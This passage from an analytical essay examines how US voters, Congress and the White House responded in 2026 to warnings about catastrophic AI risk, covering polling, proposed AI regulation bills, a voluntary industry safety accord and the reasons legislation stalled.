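People can say they are worried about something without giving less weight to anything else, but voting on it requires that tradeoff. Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, *The Argument*, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent thought humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Exactly a quarter of all the voters polled expected extinction and left AI out of their top two. They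 made up about 93 percent of those who expected extinction.

Some respondents may have thought extinction was likely but centuries away. Others may have thought politicians could do nothing about it. Even so, it is hard to believe that most had thought through their answers, because someone who really expects everyone to die would normally care more about that than about petrol prices. Similarly, Coleman and colleagues found that a lesson in expected loss did not change how people ranked extinction against healthcare.

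If concern means salience, Wiener's expectation looks much more accurate. Researchers who resign or devote their careers to the problem give it a priority that hardly any voter gave it in June.

That poll came three months before the warnings, so it is a baseline rather than a measure of what mattered to people in November. The election results don't show much about that either. Democrats won control of Congress and take over in January 2027, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. The votes against data centres were in a sense about AI, but mainly about electricity, water and noise. A poll by the newsletter Transformer, described in its article *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), gives more direct evidence. It found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown, though they may not choose a president for that reason.

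### What happened to the bills

In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked congressional leaders to hold a vote on their existing bill to create a federal programme for assessing and monitoring AI systems. In their letter, they relied more on the summer's hacking incidents than on the forecasts of extinction. They said the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do.

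On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet department to police the AI industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). A week later Hawley held a hearing on AI agents that attack computer systems. His call for regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of such agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Unlike a fine, the threat of prison can deter an executive whose company could never pay for the damage.

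More proposals followed in October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier to sue developers, and a framework from the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee for "catastrophic" AI risks.

By 4 December Congress had passed none of these. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on advanced AI, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Their count did not include the Hawley–Blumenthal bill or Sanders's ban.

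- The FRONTIER Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how quickly models improve.

SAFE is the only bill with a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, half of the three years in Paul Christiano's warning. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

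Attention in Congress had not faded after three months, and the December bills were more detailed and demanding than the September ideas. But three months is a short time. Flood insurance take-up was still near its peak a year after a flood and took about nine years to return to its old level.

### The White House accord and the slowdown talks

The executive branch moved faster, although Trump had called the danger a hoax. On 29 September he signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the commitment as self-regulation focused on independent audits and internal controls.

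The commitment had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company has until 31 December to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and to hire an outside auditor. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing the date. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. The government may be doing more in practice than the accord requires, since Hashim and colleagues say Schiff's licensing scheme would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

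Audits do not slow AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for a slowdown by mid-September, but companies that agree among themselves to hold back a product risk breaking competition law. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In early December Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman were calling for standards to keep people in control of AI, which falls short of an agreed slowdown.

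### Why Congress had not acted

The electoral calendar explains some of the delay. The House was about to leave for six weeks, and many Democrats talked about AI as something they would deal with in 2027 if they won. A party that expects to gain power has good reason to wait and write the law itself. If Hubinger's estimate is spread evenly over the decade, the four months from September to January carry a 0.35 percent chance of extinction, or 28 million expected deaths. A law passed in September could have prevented only part of that, perhaps a very small part, but anyone who believed the estimate would still have considered four months a long delay.

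The recess was also a choice, since Speaker Mike Johnson had time for a bill on data centres that month. He said Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. Trump wrote in his post that China's president, Xi Jinping, would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. Rivalry with China helps explain the Republican leaders' position, but voters seem less convinced that the race comes first. In the Fox News poll, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach to staying ahead of countries like China.

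Those leaders could ignore public opinion because so few people voted on it, which is a variation on the missing constituency. A huge number of people were worried, but in June hardly any of them ranked AI first or second. The concern was also becoming more partisan. In the Politico poll, 58 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 wanted a pause, compared with 44 percent of Trump voters. If conservatives stay where they were in 2023 while liberals become more worried, Republican leaders will have even less reason to act.

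Disbelief may matter as much as any of these causes. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax would have reason to oppose a law against it even without a short term or a Chinese rival. Yet Trump signed the accord two weeks after writing that post. He gave up very little by signing, and the companies had agreed to it. California's governor made a similar choice when he vetoed SB 1047 and then signed a law that mostly required companies to publish their plans.
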